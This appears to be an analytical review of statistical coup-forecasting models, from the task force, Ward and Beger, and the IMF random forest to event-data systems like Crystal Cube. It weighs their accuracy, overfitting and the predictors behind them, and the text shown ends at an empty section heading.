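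Suppose the list covers 160 countries and the base rate is 1.2 percent, so about two countries have a coup attempt each year (160 × 0.012 = 1.9). The user flags the top fifth, or 32 countries. If this catches 80 percent of the attempts, it finds about 1.5 of them, and precision is 1.5 divided by 32, or just under 5 percent. Over ten years, the user would raise 320 flags and catch about 15 of about 19 attempts, with about 305 false alarms.

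The model is good at ruling countries out but poor at picking out the one that will have a coup. The 128 unflagged countries would have about four coups between them in ten years, an annual risk of 0.3 percent each. A flagged country is 16 times as likely to have a coup as an unflagged one. The task force's test and Ulfelder's estimate for his top fifth fit the same pattern. The task force's test had a precision of 7 percent against a base rate of 1.7 percent. Ward and Beger remarked that many conflict forecasts seem to end up with an AUC-ROC of about 0.8.

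Small differences between the scores mean little. The 2010–19 test had only 18 country-years with an attempt, including one with both a successful and a failed coup, so the score of 0.810 has a margin of error of about 0.12 in either direction, by the usual approximation. There are too few cases to tell whether the 2020 method was better than the 2017 one, or whether failed attempts are easier to predict than successful coups. Testing a single year is even less informative. There were no coups in 2018, according to The Conversation's *No coups occurred in 2018. Will next year be so stable?*, so recall and both areas under the curve are undefined for that year.

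### Do coup models overfit?

With so few events, a model might do well in tests even if much of its apparent skill is due to chance. Baillie and colleagues raised this problem for models that predict only one type of instability. Their data for 1976 to 2017 contained 109 outbreaks in 5,421 country-years, a base rate of 2 percent. Of those outbreaks, 46 (about 42 percent) involved an adverse regime change. They got poor results when they modelled each type separately, so they combined the types. They argued that earlier single-type studies were probably overfitted (fitted too closely to their own data) because they used eight or ten predictors and had no separate test data.

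The studies they named were two well-known models of civil war. Coup forecasters have more events to work with. Ward and Beger's 306 attempts are nearly three times as many as the 109 outbreaks of all types combined, mainly because coups were common in the 1960s and 1970s. Ward and Beger also tested on later years. Compared with cross-validation on the earlier data, the lasso's AUC-ROC on those years rose from 0.772 to 0.842 for failed attempts and fell from 0.801 to 0.766 for successful coups. A badly overfitted model would normally do much worse on new years. Beger evidently didn't think the criticism ruled out coup models, since he is one of Baillie's co-authors and published coup forecasts for 2020.

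The lasso's AUC-PR scores are less encouraging, falling from 0.088 to 0.020 for successful coups. Part of the drop comes from coups becoming rarer, because a lower base rate reduces AUC-PR even when the model ranks cases equally well. Penalties also do not always prevent overfitting. When Baillie and colleagues tried the lasso on their own data, it scored 0.038 for 2000 to 2015, compared with 0.078 for a plain logistic regression with three predictors. The simpler model's score had also fallen, from 0.108 in the earlier years used to build it, but by no more than their simulations had led them to expect.

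Combining types of instability makes the warning less specific. An official who wants to know whether the army will move against the president learns only that some kind of instability, possibly an ethnic war, is relatively likely. When Goldstone and colleagues fitted their model to adverse regime changes alone, it classified 88 percent correctly, better than for instability as a whole. But they fitted seven coefficients to 49 outbreaks and measured accuracy on the same data, so the result does little to address concerns about overfitting. A stronger argument for combining events is that the boundaries between them are unclear. Predictive Heuristics pointed out in 2014 that a protest campaign can succeed only if the army at least stands aside, which makes some coups hard to distinguish from uprisings.

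The evidence suggests that coup models overfit modestly in the details but that their broad ranking of risk is reliable. Ward and Beger also described a form of overfitting that their published test cannot rule out, in which a researcher looks at the test results, changes the model and tests again, gradually fitting the model to the test. Only forecasts published before the event avoid this, but the public series of such forecasts are short, and each year adds only a few coups to check them against.

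### Are the forecasts any use?

According to *Predicting Regime Change*, the executive director of One Earth Future handed CoupCast to the University of Central Florida partly because he had come to doubt that its predictions could have a meaningful effect on policy. Better accuracy would not necessarily have resolved that doubt. An accurate ranking will not change a decision if nobody has a response ready, or if officials already worry about the countries at the top.

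Africa Is a Country's *A year of coups* (2014) objected to Ulfelder's map partly because it was unclear how some of his variables, such as the length of a country's independence or the identity of its last coloniser, could affect the risk of a coup. A variable can identify risky countries without causing coups, so this objection matters less to a forecaster than to an official who wants to reduce the risk. Ward and Beger conceded that they could not say much about why one country's risk was higher than another's, and that country experts know far more about events in a particular place.

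Their defence was that experts are hard to compare. If specialists on 20 countries all report worrying trends, someone still has to decide which to listen to first, whereas a model puts all the countries on one scale. They also cited research showing that many experts predict poorly when they have to make specific forecasts. Ulfelder had made a related case in July 2013 in a reply to a post by Salehyan, which Good Authority lists under a headline about how forecasting conflict can improve foreign policy decisions.

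People can also make probability forecasts that others can check. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa in the next six months?* (2025) collected estimates from a crowd of forecasters, who put the chance at 28 percent for April to October 2025. Africa had nine successful coups from the start of 2020 to that April, and at that average rate the chance of at least one in six months would be about 58 percent. The crowd presumably gave more weight to the quiet period since Gabon's 2023 coup. Soldiers took power in Madagascar in October 2025, but one question is far too little evidence to show whether people or simple averages forecast better.

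Defenders of the models mostly present them as a way to decide which countries to examine more closely. Students at the London School of Economics (LSE) built two models on data from 150 countries between 1980 and 2024. In LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, they call the result a screening tool rather than a forecast and suggest following it up with research on the politics of each flagged country. In the worked example above, about one flag in 21 comes before a coup. Flagging is therefore worthwhile if one correct warning saves more than is spent responding to 21 flags, which could easily be the case if each response takes an analyst a day.

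A weakness of screening is that the list changes slowly. If the same countries are at the top every year, officials learn little from each new edition. The LSE students therefore also compare each country's risk with its own past average. In Haiti in 2024, for example, the model's score was about 0.3, which was 1.57 standard deviations above the country's norm, weeks before what the students count as a coup. They describe 0.3 as relatively low, but a true 30 percent chance of a coup would be very high for any country, so their scores are better read as rankings than as probabilities.

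Even cautious forecasts can cause offence. A headline linked beneath Ward and Beger's 2017 post reports that Thailand's defence ministry considered an "11% chance" of a coup unlikely, although an 11% chance already means that a coup is unlikely.

A list of countries ranked by coup risk helps people decide where to focus only if someone keeps it up to date. In March 2026 the forecast page at Predictive Heuristics still showed the risks for 2020. Ward and Beger published their code under an open licence, so another team could update the data and run the models again.

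## Which conditions predict coups in data the model has not seen?

Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups, as Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt noted in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?* (2016). Most studies test whether a proposed cause fits past coups, and very few test whether it improves forecasts for later years. The evidence for better forecasts is strongest for poverty and regime type, followed by a history of coups. These predictors help much more in identifying which countries are at risk than in predicting when a coup will happen.

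### Significant variables and useful ones

A statistically significant variable can still be of little use for forecasting. Significance means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect as large as the one observed. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 country-years, half of them with a border dispute. Coups occur in 2.5 percent of the years with a dispute and 1.5 percent of the years without, which makes 125 coups against 75. The variable is highly significant, because chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a thousand samples. But a forecaster who flags every country-year with a dispute catches 125 of the 200 coups and raises 4,875 false alarms. The AUC-ROC is 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

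Civil war researchers identified this problem before anyone raised it for coups. *The perils of policy by p-value* (Ward, Greenhill and Bakke, 2010) compared the statistical significance of each variable in two of the most influential civil war models with its predictive power. The paper concluded that significance can be misleading about which variables matter most, and that policy advice based on such models usually relies on significance alone.

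In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (2013), Michael Ward, Metternich and colleagues tested James Fearon and David Laitin's famous civil war model on later years. They projected each country's estimated risk for 1999 over 2000 to 2009, a period with 40 outbreaks of war in 1,310 country-years. At a probability threshold of 50 percent, the model predicted two of the outbreaks and raised no false alarms. At 10 percent, it predicted 15 but raised 245 false alarms. Many of the model's variables had been statistically significant, but its overall AUC-ROC was 0.65.

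The test was harsh because Fearon and Laitin had not set out to forecast, and the projection kept each country's annual risk at its 1999 level for the whole decade. It also added up risk over time, starting again only after a new war broke out. If a country with a constant 5 percent annual risk stayed at peace for three years, its accumulated risk reached 14 percent, above the 10 percent threshold for an alarm. This must have caused some of the 245 false alarms. The AUC-ROC for 2000, before any risk had accumulated, was still only 0.59, but that year had only three outbreaks, so the figure is weak evidence by itself.

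### Three million regressions

A significant result can also depend on which other variables the researcher includes. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt collected 42 statistical studies of coups and found that even the most common variable, income per person, appeared in fewer than 80 percent of them. With that much freedom to choose variables, a researcher can usually find a combination that supports a favourite theory.

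Extreme bounds analysis deals with this by running all the combinations. Gassebner and colleagues applied it to 66 factors, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Each regression had the form

coup = β_M M + β_F F + β_Z Z + error

Every regression includes the terms in M, which are income per person, the previous year's growth, democracy, whether the country had ever had a coup, and the time since the last one. F is the factor under test, and Z is any combination of up to three of the remaining factors. This gives around 32,500 regressions for each factor when countries are compared within regions, and over three million in total.

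Under the original version of the method, a factor fails if its estimated effect could be positive in one regression and negative in another, so a single unusual regression can disqualify it. Gassebner and colleagues used a more forgiving rule, calling a factor robust if at least 90 percent of the distribution of its estimates lay on the same side of zero. They ran the analysis twice, first comparing countries within the same region and then comparing each country only with itself at other times. The table shows the share on one side of zero for selected factors, where 0.5 means no consistent direction.

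| Factor | Effect on coup risk | Within regions | Within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government crises | raises | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Growth in the previous year | lowers | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Any earlier coup | raises (within regions) | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Civil war | raises | below 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Secure property rights | lowers | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Share of democracies in the region | lowers | 0.90 | 0.91 |
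| Income per person | no robust effect | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Democracy | no robust effect | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence were the most reliable predictors. Purges and state repression also passed in both versions. Population growth did too, but unexpectedly, faster growth went with fewer coups. The effect of economic growth is consistent but small. If growth is five percentage points slower, the average estimate implies that the risk of a coup in a given year rises by a little under one percentage point.

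None of these regressions was tested out of sample, so the results do not measure forecasting skill. Running three million regressions shows that a result does not depend on the choice of control variables, but it adds no new coups on which to test that result. The published tables also mark growth as lagged by one year but show no lag for government crises, purges or strikes. A new junta often purges its opponents, so a purge recorded in the same year as a coup may be a consequence of it, and would have come too late for a forecaster to use.

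A factor that fails the test may still matter, as Gassebner and colleagues stress. Their regressions fit straight lines and divide regimes only into democracies and autocracies. If coups are most common under regimes that mix the two, that division will hide much of the pattern.

### The IMF's test on 2020 to 2022

Cebotari and colleagues trained a random forest of 1,000 trees on data from 192 countries from 1970 to 2019, using 55 predictors measured a year before the outcome, and kept 2020 to 2022 for testing. They tuned the forest by repeatedly training it on earlier years and scoring it on the next two, starting with training data up to 2009 and a test on 2010 and 2011. They chose the random forest over XGBoost, a related method in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

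On the 2020–22 data, the forest had an AUC-ROC of 0.878. Ten countries had coups, and all of them except Myanmar were among the 25 countries with the highest average predicted risk. Picking 25 of the 192 countries at random would have caught one or two. *State Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2025), a wider study by the same team of why states break down, repeats these results.

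The score is higher than the 0.81 that Ward and Beger's method reached for 2010 to 2019, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The IMF's test years contain only about a dozen country-years with a coup, which gives a margin of error of about 0.13. The team did not publish the AUC-PR. They also withheld the results for high-risk countries that had not had a coup, because of sensitivities, so outsiders cannot see where the false alarms were or score the model on later coups such as Madagascar's in 2025.

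Nine out of ten is also a somewhat generous count. The ranking uses each country's average estimate for 2020 to 2022, and a recent coup is one of the model's main warning signs. Mali's 2020 coup raised its estimates for the next two years, which helped put it on the list. Niger and Gabon are better evidence because their coups came in the summer of 2023, after the years the forecasts covered, and both countries were already ranked high.

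Machine learning had already been used to predict coups when Cebotari and colleagues described their 2024 paper as the first, to the best of their knowledge, to do so. Ward and Beger had used a random forest for their 2017 forecasts, and CoupCast had also used one.

### What the IMF model relies on

A forest of 1,000 trees has no list of coefficients to read, so the IMF team used Shapley values to find out which predictors mattered. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Here the predictors are the players, and the payout is the difference between one country's estimated risk and the average. For predictor k, the Shapley value is

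φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {k}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of predictors other than k, where n is the total number of predictors, |S| is the number in S, and f(S) is the model's estimate using only the predictors in S. The sum is the average change in the estimate when k is added, over all the orders in which the predictors could be added.

Suppose the average risk is 3 percent and there are two predictors. For one country, knowing only that the economy is shrinking raises the estimate to 5 percent. Knowing only that there was a recent coup raises it to 8 percent, and knowing both raises it to 14 percent. The shrinking economy adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The recent coup adds 5 or 9, so its value is 7. Together they account for the 11 points between 3 and 14 percent.

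Across all countries from 1970 to 2019, a young population and a recent coup were the strongest predictors, followed by low income, weak growth, political instability, conflict and a lack of democracy. Most of the effects level off. Higher income stops reducing the estimated risk at about 2,500 dollars per person, adjusted for local prices, and faster growth stops reducing it at 5 or 6 percent. The risk is low in both the most autocratic and the most liberal regimes, and higher in those between. These nonlinear effects help explain why income and democracy rank high here but failed the extreme bounds analysis, which fits straight lines.

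The ranking describes only how the model arrived at its estimates for the years it was trained on. The test on 2020 to 2022 supports the 55 predictors as a group, but it doesn't show that any particular one improved the forecasts. To test a single predictor, the team would have had to remove it, train the forest again and see whether the forecasts for later years got worse.

### Structural conditions and shocks

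Cebotari and colleagues divide the predictors into structural ones, such as poverty and inequality, and stressors, which can change within a year. They also studied the stressors by comparing 86 variables in the years around coups with the same variables in quieter times. A year before a coup, growth was on average more than one percentage point lower than in quiet times, and about two points lower in low-income countries. Government crises, cabinet changes and social unrest were also more common the year before a coup, and even more common in the year of the coup. With 86 variables and several subsamples, a few differences would appear by chance, but most theories of coups would predict these ones.

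In the model, weak growth raises the estimated risk of a coup more in poor, unequal or badly governed countries, and strong growth lowers it more. In countries with solid institutions, growth hardly changes the estimate. The team concludes from this that aid and better economic policy reduce the risk of coups most in fragile states.

Part of this amplification is arithmetic. Suppose a recession doubles the odds of a coup everywhere. A country at 0.1 percent goes to 0.2 percent, while a country at 5 percent goes to about 9.5 percent. The second country's risk rises by about 45 times as many percentage points, although the odds doubled in both. Amplification would appear in Shapley values on the probability scale even in this case. The policy argument still holds, because the number of coups prevented depends on percentage points. But the pattern is weaker evidence than it seems that fragile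 states respond differently to shocks.

In the test, too, the model picked up structural differences between countries more than temporary stressors, as Cebotari and colleagues say in the 2025 paper. It can identify Niger as riskier than Norway, and probably as riskier than Ghana, but it has shown little ability to predict the year of a coup. A much simpler list of poor countries with a coup in the past two decades might have caught many of the same cases, but the team did not test one.

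The predictors' weights also change over time. Economic instability and weak policies contributed heavily to the estimates from the 1970s to the 1990s, when many of the coups were in Latin America. Since then, political instability has become more important. This fits what Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues found for instability in general.

### The coup trap

Coups are concentrated in countries that have had them before, a pattern political scientists call the coup trap. About 80 percent of the countries with any coup since 1950 have had more than one, and Bolivia has had the most, with 23. In the IMF model, the risk drops substantially only after about 23 years without a coup.

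A coup might make the next one easier by showing officers that a plot can succeed, or lasting conditions, such as weak courts and a politicised army, might cause all of a country's coups. The extreme bounds analysis gives some support to both explanations. Countries with an earlier coup are clearly at higher risk than others in the same region, but the effect has no consistent direction in comparisons of each country with itself over time. This is partly because the variable can change only once, at a country's first coup. The terms for time since the last coup remained jointly significant in most within-country regressions, which suggests that a recent coup adds some risk of its own.

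Students at the LSE found that a coup in the past five years raised a country's predicted risk by about 10 percentage points. A forecaster can use this pattern without knowing its cause. But the students' scores seem too high to be true probabilities, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

### The army and the courts

Military influence in government was the strongest predictor in the LSE project, more than six times as important as the next one. Officers who already influence civilian decisions need less additional power to take full control. The measure probably overlaps with the coup trap, since the military will usually have a lot of influence in a country where soldiers seized power two years ago.

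The project also found that stronger judicial constraints on the leader went with a higher risk of a coup, the opposite of what one would expect. The students suggest that in countries where power is highly concentrated, the ruling group uses the courts as a weapon. The result may also be a statistical artifact, because judicial constraints and democracy tend to rise together. When a model contains two closely related measures, one can take the wrong sign while the other captures the real effect. Refitting the model without the democracy measure would show whether this is happening.

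Growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors in the project, which appears to contradict the other two studies. The students think economic decline leads to coups mainly by weakening institutions and leaving governments unable to pay their soldiers. If so, growth will add little to the predictions of a model that already includes measures of institutions.

The LSE article gives no accuracy score, so readers cannot check whether any of these variables improves forecasts. Its main example is Burkina Faso in 2022, for which nine of the ten most similar past cases went on to have coups, but one well-chosen success is weak evidence. The article also reports two complete misses, the attacks on the United States Capitol in 2021 and on Brazil's government buildings in 2023, though many definitions would not count either as a coup.

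Rulers also try to protect themselves through coup-proofing, which includes splitting the armed forces into rival units so that no single commander can act alone, and paying officers well to keep them loyal. Gassebner and colleagues tested several military variables, including the effective number of separate military organisations, the size of the forces and spending per soldier, and found that none was robust.

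The evidence on military spending is mixed. In the IMF model, a rise in spending lowers the estimated risk of a coup and a cut raises it. In the LSE project, rising spending went with a higher risk in regimes between democracy and autocracy. Both patterns could be real, because governments increase military spending when the risk of a coup is higher, according to research by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler that Cebotari and colleagues cite. A model that includes only spending and coups will then make spending look useless or harmful even when it lowers the risk.

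Rival units might also matter more once a coup is under way. If a presidential guard stays loyal and fights, the coup may fail, but it still counts as an attempt. The extreme bounds analysis did not separate failed attempts from successful coups, so it would have missed this effect.

### Young populations

The share of people aged 65 or over was the top predictor in the IMF's global ranking. Risk was highest where that share was below about 5 percent, as in Chad, Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso, and it stopped falling once the share reached 5 or 6 percent.

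Gassebner and colleagues tested nearly the same thing, the ratio of people over 64 to people of working age, and it was not robust. The levelling-off could explain some of the disagreement, because moving from 3 to 6 percent matters in the IMF model while moving from 10 to 20 percent does not. Another possible reason is that all their regressions included income and past coups, which are closely tied to age structure. Countries with few old people tend to have high birth rates and short life expectancies, and both are associated with poverty.

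Age structure may therefore be serving as a general measure of development, much as infant mortality does in other models. It can still be used in a forecast. United Nations estimates of age structure exist for almost every country, whereas Ward and Beger lost many of their cases because income figures were missing. But age structure changes too slowly to help predict when a coup will happen, and its first place in one ranking does not show that young people cause coups.

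### Do coups spread?

Cebotari and colleagues found that 65 percent of coups since 1950 followed a coup in a neighbouring country within the previous five years. This figure means little without the same percentage for country-years with no coup. Many of those also followed a neighbour's coup, because coups are concentrated in a few regions.

Studies disagree on whether coups are contagious. Good Authority's *are coups really contagious* cites a 1975 study that found coups spreading worldwide and later work that found the same in Africa. It also cites a study of Latin America over 106 years, which found that a coup made coups in neighbouring countries less likely.

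Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, argue that the earlier methods could not tell contagion from risky countries being next to each other, or from a common shock, such as a jump in food prices, hitting a whole region at once. They ran their own extreme bounds analysis, varying the definition of which countries are connected, and found no sign that coups spread, although protests and transitions to democracy did. They attribute the difference to the people involved, since the things that inspire a crowd to copy protesters abroad are unlikely to persuade a small group of plotters.

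The regional measure of recent coups also failed in a second broad test, by Gassebner and colleagues. *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, attributes a cluster of six successful and three failed coups within 12 months to coincidence among countries that were already prone to coups.

In the IMF model, however, coups in neighbouring Mali, Burkina Faso and Chad were an important reason for Niger's high estimate. The two findings are compatible. A coup next door can be a sign of a problem that both countries share, such as a spreading insurgency, even if plotters in one country aren't copying those in the other. Including neighbouring coups would then improve a model only if it lacked good data on the shared problem.

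### How well each predictor is supported

The grades below depend on how well models forecast events in years after the data used to build them. A predictor is "good" if it was part of more than one model that ranked later events well, including one with few predictors. It is "moderate" if it was part of at least one such model and the evidence from past data is mostly consistent, and "weak" if that evidence conflicts. Goldstone and colleagues' four-variable model counts for a lot here because each of its few predictors had to contribute much of its accuracy, although it forecast instability in general and not only coups.

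No predictor gets a higher grade than "good", because none of these tests isolated one predictor's contribution. Such a test would need far more coups than the dozen or so in the test years. With so few, a useful predictor could improve the AUC-ROC by 0.02, but that gain couldn't be distinguished from chance because the margin of error is six times as large.

| Predictor | Evidence from past data | Evidence from later years | Support |
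|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty, measured by income or infant mortality | Ranks high in the IMF model; income not robust in the extreme bounds analysis | Part of the four-variable model, Ward and Beger's models and the IMF model | Good |
| Regime type, with the highest risk between democracy and autocracy | Similar pattern in the IMF and LSE models; a simple democracy measure is not robust | Part of the four-variable model and the IMF model | Good |
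| Earlier and recent coups | Strong in all three coup studies, less clear within countries | Part of the IMF model | Moderate |
| Conflict and political instability | Robust, but some measures may include the coup's own effects | Part of the IMF model; the four-variable model used conflict in neighbouring countries | Moderate |
| Slow growth | Robust but small; weak in the LSE project | Part of the IMF model, which relied more on structure | Weak |
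| Young population | First in the IMF ranking; a similar measure is not robust | Part of the IMF model | Weak |
| Coups in neighbouring countries | Conflicting studies; no effect in the two broadest | Part of the IMF model | Weak |
| Military spending | Opposite signs in different studies | Part of the IMF model | Weak |
| Rival armed units | Not robust for coup attempts | None | Untested |
| Military influence in government | Strongest predictor in the LSE project | No published score | Untested |
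| Judicial constraints | Unexpected sign in the LSE project | No published score | Untested |

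## Can news data warn of a coup weeks ahead?

The conditions that best identify risky countries, such as poverty and regime type, barely change from one month to the next. News changes faster, so some forecasters have turned to event data, which software or human coders extract from news reports. These data can show a crisis building, which helps when a coup grows out of one, as in Thailand in 2014. They help much less when a few officers plan in secret. In a detailed test published in 2014, a model that made monthly forecasts caught two of eight irregular leadership changes and raised 25 false alarms.

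### From news reports to event counts

An event record states "who did what to whom", in the words of *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (2023), usually with a date and a place. Software creates the record by picking out the people or groups in a news story, working out who acted on whom, and giving the action a code from a fixed list. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of Salaheddine Sidhoum, an Algerian protesting against abuses by the security forces. A report that he announced a hunger strike should be coded as "threaten", a form of verbal conflict, while a report that he staged one should be coded as "protest", a form of material conflict. The source and target are the same in both records, so the code depends entirely on the verb.

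Schrodt (2023) traces this work back to a scheme from 1965, under which students and naval cadets coded New York Times stories by hand. Its successor CAMEO has more than 250 codes, while the newer PLOVER has 18 event types. Forecasters often simplify further by sorting events into verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict. They then count how many of each a country had in a month. A count of dissidents' threats against the government can go into a model alongside income or infant mortality.

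Many records are incomplete. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) started with 2.23 million records from POLECAT, a dataset coded with PLOVER, and kept only the quarter, about 556,000, that named enough participants to show who acted on whom. A record of a threat is of little use to a coup forecaster if it doesn't show whether a general or a trade union made it.

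### Which datasets are still updated?

| Dataset | Coded by | Period covered | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT | Software | 1979 onward | Apparently still collecting |
| ICEWS | Software | 1991 to April 2023 | Discontinued |
| POLECAT | Software | 2018 onward | Designed for weekly releases |
| ACLED | People | Varies by country | Updated during 2026 |

ICEWS came out of an American defence project, and its successor, POLECAT, draws on more than a thousand sources in seven languages. According to *POLECAT Documentation*, new data will be released weekly, and Digital Today's *AI translates 25 years of news in 100 countries* describes GDELT as still collecting news. Neither source gives the date of the latest file, so anyone planning a live forecast should check that first. There is clearer evidence that ACLED, which covers political violence and protest, is up to date, because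 the log in its *Data update* includes new coverage of a Brazilian state from January 2026.

Event counts also depend on how much news there is to code, so extra reporting could look like extra unrest in a model's data. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, found that GDELT's counts grew exponentially along with online news, while the ICEWS team had largely corrected for this from 2001 onward. The problem also affects human-coded data. ACLED added three sources for Haiti in January 2025 and warns users that this raised the country's event counts by about 5 percent.

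Differences between countries are much larger. From 2001 to 2013, ICEWS recorded fewer than 300 events per million people in Cameroon and Madagascar, and more than 40,000 in Israel and Lebanon. If reporters cover every small protest in rich countries but only the largest ones in Africa, protests may seem unrelated to the fall of leaders even where they are a warning sign. Beger and colleagues tried unsuccessfully to correct for this using each country's total number of events.

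### The 2014 forecasts of irregular leadership change

Beger and colleagues prepared forecasts for the Political Instability Task Force covering April to September 2014. Their data covered up to 168 countries from March 2001 to March 2014, or about 26,000 country-months. Irregular leadership changes occurred 45 times, a base rate of 0.17 percent per country-month.

Powell and Thyne's data list only 16 of the 45 events as coups. Most of the others were protests or rebellions that forced a leader out, including the austerity protests that led Romania's prime minister, Emil Boc, to resign in 2012. The data also include 16 failed coups, none of which were among the 45. The model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it predicts coup attempts.

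The team used split-population models. An ordinary duration model estimates how long it will be until an event and assumes that every country will have one eventually. A split-population model allows for countries such as Switzerland, which are practically immune. It splits the forecast into two parts:

chance of a change this month = chance that the country is at risk × chance of a change this month if it is at risk

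The model estimates both parts together by maximising this likelihood:

L = ∏ [(1 − π) f(tᵢ)]^δᵢ × [π + (1 − π) S(tᵢ)]^(1 − δᵢ)

Here π is the probability that a country is immune, and tᵢ is the length of quiet spell i. For countries at risk, f(t) is the probability density of a change after t months, and S(t) is the probability of getting through t months without one. δᵢ is 1 if the spell ended in a change and 0 if it was still running when the data ended. The first bracket covers a spell that ended in a change, which must belong to a country at risk. The second covers a spell that is still running, which may belong to an immune country or to one at risk where no change has happened yet.

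Suppose a country starts with a 50 percent chance of being at risk, and a quarter of at-risk countries would have stayed quiet for as long as it has. Its chance of being at risk is then (0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 20 percent. If at-risk countries have a 2 percent chance of a change next month, this country's chance is 0.20 × 0.02, or 0.4 percent.

Both parts also depend on predictors. The team put slow-moving ones, such as income, in the first part and fast-moving ones, mostly event counts, in the second. They built seven such models, each on one theme: the leader's characteristics, public discontent, global instability, protest, contagion, internal conflict and finance. They averaged the seven models' predictions, giving more weight to models that had been accurate between January 2010 and April 2012 and whose predictions differed from the rest.

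The contagion model got 68 percent of the weight and the internal conflict model 29 percent, leaving 3 percent for the other five. The contagion model measured resistance and repression in nearby countries, not coups, so its high weight is consistent with the evidence that coups rarely spread.

### How accurate were they?

The test period ran from May 2012 to March 2014. The table compares the results from that period with two other sets of figures in the paper that look better.

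| Data | An alarm is correct if | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test period, monthly | a change happens that month | 25% | 7.4% |
| All months, 2001–14 | a change happens that month | 9% | 5% |
| All months, 2001–14 | a change happens within six months | – | 52% |
| Test period, combined into years | a change happens that year | 50% | 44% |

The test period had eight months with a change, and the model caught two of them, a recall of 25 percent. It raised 27 alarms in all, for a precision of 7.4 percent. That is about 35 times the base rate for the period, which is real skill, but 25 of the alarms were false.

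The 52 percent precision counts near misses as correct. Over the whole period the model raised 81 alarms, of which 4 were in the right month and another 38 were within six months of a change. Most of those years had been used to fit or weight the models, and the paper doesn't say that an alarm had to come before the change to count. The main text also pairs this precision with the 25 percent recall from the test period, but the matching recall is 9 percent.

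The yearly figures can't be compared with those of the annual models either. An annual model makes one forecast before the year begins, but Beger and colleagues combined twelve monthly forecasts, each using data from the month before. If a leader fell in March, the forecasts for April to December could use news of the fall and still count towards that year's score. This may partly explain why the AUC-ROC was higher for years (0.959) than for months (0.839).

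It is also unclear how much the news data helped. In the monthly test, the public discontent model, which times events using reports of protests and threats, had an AUC-ROC of 0.820, and the protest model scored 0.752. The finance model, which times events using inflation and currency reserves, scored 0.787. With only eight changes to predict, the margin of error for scores like these is about 0.17, so the test cannot show whether news gives better timing than financial data.

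### Thailand, May 2014

Thailand's army seized power on 22 May 2014, two weeks after the team delivered its report. The team announced on its blog, Predictive Heuristics, that Thailand had been fourth on the list, with a 9 percent chance of an irregular leadership change within six months. A later version of the paper, based on updated data about leaders, puts Thailand fifth with 6 percent.

Thailand's forecast risk of 9 percent over six months was about nine times the base rate, which is about 1 percent for a six-month period. In the comments, Andreas Beger said it was 50 times the base rate, but he was comparing the six-month forecast with a monthly rate.

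A reader replied that anyone who followed The Economist could draw up a similar list. The objection has some merit, because Thailand had a long history of coups and had been through six months of protests, and protest leaders had asked the army as early as December to step in. Ukraine and Bosnia, the top two countries on the list, had no coup in those six months. To answer the reader, the team would have needed to compare its list with one that an informed person wrote at the same time.

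In the public discontent model, Thailand was always at risk, but its monthly probability spiked three months before the 2006 coup and rose again around March 2014, before that year's coup. Annual models can't show changes within a year. Both coups followed long public confrontations, though, which makes Thailand a favourable case for a method based on news.

### Crystal Cube and a framework for the African Union

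Crystal Cube is a later system that uses a recurrent neural network, which reads data in sequence and carries information forward from earlier months. Other neural networks first compress 1,591 World Bank development indicators into 30 numbers and 263 monthly series of GDELT news event data into another 60.

The network was trained on data from 1999 to 2011 and tested on data from 2012 to 2020, which included 94 leadership changes in 18,036 country-months. The 2014 study's test included only eight changes. For forecasts one month ahead, the network's AUC-ROC was 0.774, compared with 0.699 for a random forest. The network also did better than the 2014 ensemble on the 2014 study's test months, though those months had very few events.

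The larger number of events comes partly from a looser definition. The developers graded each change of leader on a scale from 0 for a customary handover to 1 for a coup or assassination. The network's listed successes include David Cameron's resignation after the Brexit referendum, which scored 0.2, and Theresa May's departure in 2019. The network also flagged Sudan shortly before the army removed Omar al-Bashir in April 2019. But the developers didn't report its performance on coups separately, so it's unclear whether it forecasts coups better or worse than party revolts.

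False alarms would also be a problem. The developers set the alarm threshold so that 2 percent of the quiet months in the training data triggered it. At that rate, the test period would have had about 360 false alarms. Even if the network had caught all 94 changes, only about one alarm in five would have been correct.

Another, smaller flaw in the design is that the developers filled gaps in the World Bank data by interpolation, which estimates a missing value from the values on either side of it. Someone forecasting at the time would not have had the later value.

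Masunda (2025), in *Predicting coups in real time*, recommends a random forest that would give the African Union continuous estimates of coup risk from news, economic data and information about the armed forces. Masunda says the model could have given three to six months' warning of Guinea's coup in September 2021. Beforehand, President Alpha Condé had changed the constitution to win a third term, bread and petrol prices had jumped, and the government had cut the army's budget. The coup leader, Mamady Doumbouya, had complained that his special forces unit lacked resources and was in conflict with the defence minister.

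These are plausible warning signs, but Masunda chose them knowing the coup had happened, and reports no scores for a fitted model. The accuracy figures in the article, some above 95 percent, come from other studies and other prediction tasks. A real test would set the list of indicators in advance, apply it every month to all 55 member states, and count how often prices rose and budgets fell without a coup. The most informative indicators would also be the hardest to collect, since Masunda lists military intelligence reports as the source for the quarrel with the minister.

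### People, hybrids and language models

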